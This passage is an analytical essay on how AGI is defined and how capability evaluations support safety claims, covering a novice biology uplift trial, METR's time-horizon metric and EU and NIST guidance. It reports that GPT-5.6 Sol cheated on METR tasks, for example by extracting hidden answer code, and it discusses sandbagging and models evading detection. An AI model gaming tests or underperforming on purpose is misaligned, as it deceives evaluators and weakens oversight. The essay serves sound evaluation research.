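One option is to stipulate a definition of "AGI" for a particular purpose. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2045. If the first means a system that passes ARC-AGI-3 and the second means one that scores 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, they may agree about everything that will happen. With a shared definition, we could find out who was right. Policy can also use stipulated definitions. A law can make people adults at 18 without claiming that anybody matures on their birthday, and a law could likewise require extra checks on any AI system with a certain profile of scores.

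Contracts need such a definition even more, because money depends on it. Willison (2026) traces one example in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when AGI arrived, but its arrival would be hard to prove in court. The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly used a different condition, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit.

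An accountant could check that condition far more easily than a psychologist could check the charter's. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions, so profit doesn't show general intelligence. They are right, but this doesn't affect the contract, which would have worked just as well if the companies had called the condition "the profit target".

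The contract's definition causes trouble when people use the word elsewhere, because a reader who hears that a company has achieved AGI will expect a system that can do what people can do. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh predicts that Astra will fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation, objects that "economically valuable" contains a value judgement, since it depends on what societies choose to pay for.

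People who propose a definition of AGI may have a stake in whether AI meets it. Walsh notes that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. When Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for these systems, declared that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus called it "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester replies that critics change their criteria too. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, yet he now argues from ten other requirements that he set out in a bet.

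In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The panel could have checked a profit condition mostly by reading the accounts. To apply the charter's definition, though, it would have needed evidence about how well the systems did most kinds of paid work, which no agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft could have supplied. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* makes its payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and sets an end date of 2030. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead.

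## What must a safety evaluation of capabilities show?

A law firm that overrates a model's reasoning may approve a bad contract. AI developers and regulators make the same kind of inference with more at stake. Before a release, they want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Since they can't let people try, they test the model on safer tasks and infer from its score whether it could help with the dangerous ones.

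Suppose a model gets 80% on an exam about laboratory work. To reach a conclusion about danger, a developer has to take three steps, each of which can fail, as in the arguments Kane asks test users to set out:

1. **Tasks to score.** The 80% is a fair record of what the model can do on these questions.
2. **Score to ability.** The model would do about as well on laboratory problems that the exam leaves out.
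3. **Ability to effect.** People who have the model will get further in a real laboratory than people who don't.

The developer needs expert judgement throughout. Biologists choose the questions and decide which answers are correct. Security specialists describe the people they worry about, including how much training and money those people have. Someone also has to decide how much extra help would be too much.

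But judges cannot tell from the questions whether the model has seen them before or how it will handle a new kind of problem. Prior exposure was one of the faults that auditors found in coding benchmarks. The third step depends on people as well as the model, so even complete knowledge of the model would not be enough to establish it.

### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that leading models have outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. Benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench consist of factual questions and short computer tasks. High scores on them may not show that a model could help a beginner, though people often read them that way. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not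 know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

Hong and colleagues tested the third step directly. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

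The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the model group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

Other results were slightly better for the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

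Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 beginners would succeed without a language model, about 28 would succeed with one, but the number could be as low as 15 or as high as 52.

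Subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected a much larger effect. In a separate survey, they forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The trial's designers had also expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, because people usually learn sterile technique from a mentor, but most participants managed it. Both predictions were wrong about how beginners would behave, and reading the exam questions more carefully would not have corrected them.

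The trial does not show which step of the inference failed. Perhaps the models could not do what the tasks required. In one task, they often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Or perhaps the models could have helped more if people had known how to use them. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving a third group the best instructions that experts could get from the same models. If that group did much better, it would mean that the models have the ability but beginners fail to draw on it.

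### What the trial leaves open

With only nine completions, the main comparison is very imprecise. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The models are also out of date. Participants mostly used those available in June 2025 and had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. The trial tested beginners, so the results may not apply to trained biologists, who can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. It also didn't test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that advanced models could do.

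The trial is therefore good evidence that developers should not infer a large benefit to beginners from a high score on an expert-written exam, though it is only weak evidence that today's models are safe. More participants would not have settled whether a 1.4-fold gain would be acceptable, because that depends on how much risk people should tolerate.

### A score measured in hours

A percentage on an exam has no obvious meaning outside it. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests advanced AI models, uses a unit that sounds closer to real work, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it is not how long the model can keep running.

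METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and h is the horizon. The exponent β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

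METR's definition settles what the horizon means as a description of these tasks. The formula assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. That can fail for an individual task, just as adding 427 repeatedly is tedious for a person but easy for a computer. Applying the horizon to other work also requires assuming that the work resembles METR's tasks.

METR has used time horizons in judging risk. It estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR considered the model a low-risk improvement with respect to two dangers, AI systems taking over AI research and AI systems copying themselves and operating without human control.

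In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, and got three very different results:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

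Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. It solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if METR drops those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its horizon could be well below or well above 16 hours, depending on the scoring rule.

Each way of scoring cheating has a disadvantage. Counting it as failure shows how often the model succeeds without cheating, but underrates a model that could have solved a task honestly and found a shortcut first. Counting it as success shows how often the model gets past the checks, which could interest someone worried about hacking but is poor evidence that the model can do several weeks of engineering. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

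Rossiter could fairly say that METR should decide from its definition of the ability whether an exploit counts. But whatever the definition, METR would have to repair the tasks and run them again to find out what Sol would have done without the loopholes. It could also change the instructions, since it believes their wording affects how often models cheat.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because a single model could have departed from the trend.

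### From coding tasks to programmers' work

Even a precise time horizon would not measure how much a model helps people. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The developers expected AI tools to save them time, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use the tools.

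Those tools date from early 2025, so the 19% doesn't show how current models affect programmers' work. The more lasting result is that the developers misjudged their own work, even though they were experts in it. A time horizon measures how well a model does alone on tasks with clear instructions and fixed scoring. It leaves out the work of a developer using the model, who has to explain the problem, check the answer and make it fit a project whose standards may not be written down.

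### When a model fails the test

As Messick noticed with tests for people, a failure is harder to interpret than a success. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, withheld a tool it needed or stopped it too soon. Its developers may also have trained it to refuse such requests. The set-up alone can greatly change a score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

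Testers also can't rule out a low success rate from a small number of failures. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 30 times in a row. If its chance of success on each attempt were 10%, this would still happen about 4% of the time, so the testers can only just rule out a 10% chance. At that rate, someone who could make ten attempts and recognise a correct result would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

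A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Its point is that a test before release is the wrong kind of evidence for reassurance on this. METR would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to check.

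Developers sometimes respond to this uncertainty by assuming that a model has the dangerous ability. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. This can be sensible, since unnecessary safeguards usually do less harm than missing a real danger. But it would be a mistake to cite the label as evidence that the model had the ability.

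Testers can make a low score more convincing by including tasks they already know the model can do. If it fails those too, something is wrong with the set-up. If it passes them, testers have ruled out some faults, although the model could still be holding back on only the dangerous tasks.

### What the European code asks for

The European Union has a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to meet the requirements of its AI Act. They may also comply in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the date when enforcement begins. The code's rules on evaluation apply to the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part, lists three requirements:

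- **Internal validity:** the results are as accurate as possible within the test, for example because the model did not train on the questions.
- **External validity:** the results can stand in for how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** other people can get consistent results with the same data and methods.

Internal validity largely concerns the step from tasks to score, and external validity largely concerns the steps after it. Under the code, developers may show external validity by, for example, documenting how the test differs from the real world. This is useful but doesn't show how much the differences matter. Listing the differences between a biology exam and a laboratory would not have been enough to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial.

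The code is stricter about low scores. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out what a model can do and to reduce the risk of sandbagging. They must match the skill of people who might misuse the model and the tools it is likely to have in use. Evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and at least 20 working days is suitable for most evaluations under the code.

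The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these demands with what developers report. One practice it records is reporting results for five attempts at a question. If a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, it has a 41% chance of answering correctly at least once in five, so reporting only a single attempt could make it look much less capable.

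Developers must normally bring in independent evaluators too, but they are exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, within a small margin. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. An error that lowers the new model's score could help it qualify. The code tells developers to leave a margin for measurement errors, but this helps only if they have some idea how large those errors are.

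Independence can also be partial. The code defines independent evaluators as free from the developer's control in reaching their conclusions. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### American and international guidance

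In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues voluntary guidance, much of it still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The news site Executive Gov reports that evaluators should state the intended use and the construct they are assessing. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

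A related NIST publication distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Executive Gov notes that the two can differ and need separate calculations. The model that got 36 of the 40 reasoning items right has an accuracy of exactly 90% on those items. If they were a random sample of such items, its accuracy on the rest could plausibly be between about 77% and 96%.

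NIST's centre for AI standards also tests models itself. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards or none, which removes one reason for a misleadingly low score. NIST also started a programme that uses test data models have not seen, to address misleadingly high scores (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

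Two newer drafts concern how an AI system's abilities translate into effects. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposed a four-stage method for designing assessments of what a system does in practice. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about uplift, which is how much a system adds to what people can do without it. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use for AI, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

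Governments have made less progress together. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance from a network of institutes in ten places, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU. That guidance, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results. A regulator who followed it carefully could get a trustworthy score but would still have to work out what the score implies about danger.

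### Validating claims instead of benchmarks

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers validate each claim made from a benchmark, because the same scores can support one claim and not another. The idea comes from Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, reduces the proposal to three questions: what is the claim, what was tested, and what evidence connects the two?

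Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. If evaluators claim that a high-scoring model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, they need to show that the benchmark covers those subjects and that the model does as well on similar questions. To extend the claim to other scientific questions, they also need evidence that GPQA scores predict success on those. If they claim that the model has a general ability to reason, they need evidence of construct validity, including a nomological network, which Salaudeen and colleagues say is still missing for AI.

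The same approach works for biology:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can answer expert-written questions about laboratory work | Its answers to new questions of the same kind |
| Beginners do better in a laboratory with the model than without it | A trial like Hong and colleagues' |
| The model understands laboratory work as an expert does | How it reaches its answers, and whether it fails where experts would |
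| The model would give nobody dangerous help | Trials with skilled users as well as beginners, and strong efforts to bring out what it can do |

The second claim does not depend on the third. If a trial showed that beginners did far better with a model, a regulator could act on the result without deciding whether the model "understands" biology. Salaudeen and colleagues are right that this independence makes imperfect tests more useful, because a benchmark that fails to measure reasoning may still support a narrower claim.

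But narrowing the claim helps some people more than others. A company can stop saying that its model reasons and say only that it does well on GPQA, but a regulator deciding whether a release is safe still has to know whether the last claim in the table is true. This is a practical problem under the AI Act, which lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and so must meet stricter requirements.

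Trials also take time. While Hong and colleagues' eight-week study was running, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. A regulator who relied on trials alone would always be judging earlier models. To judge a new one, the regulator has to assume that it resembles the trial's models in the ways that affected the results. Quick benchmarks could support that assumption if researchers had shown that higher scores go with better results in the laboratory. A trial cannot show this if it lets participants choose freely among several models, as this one did.
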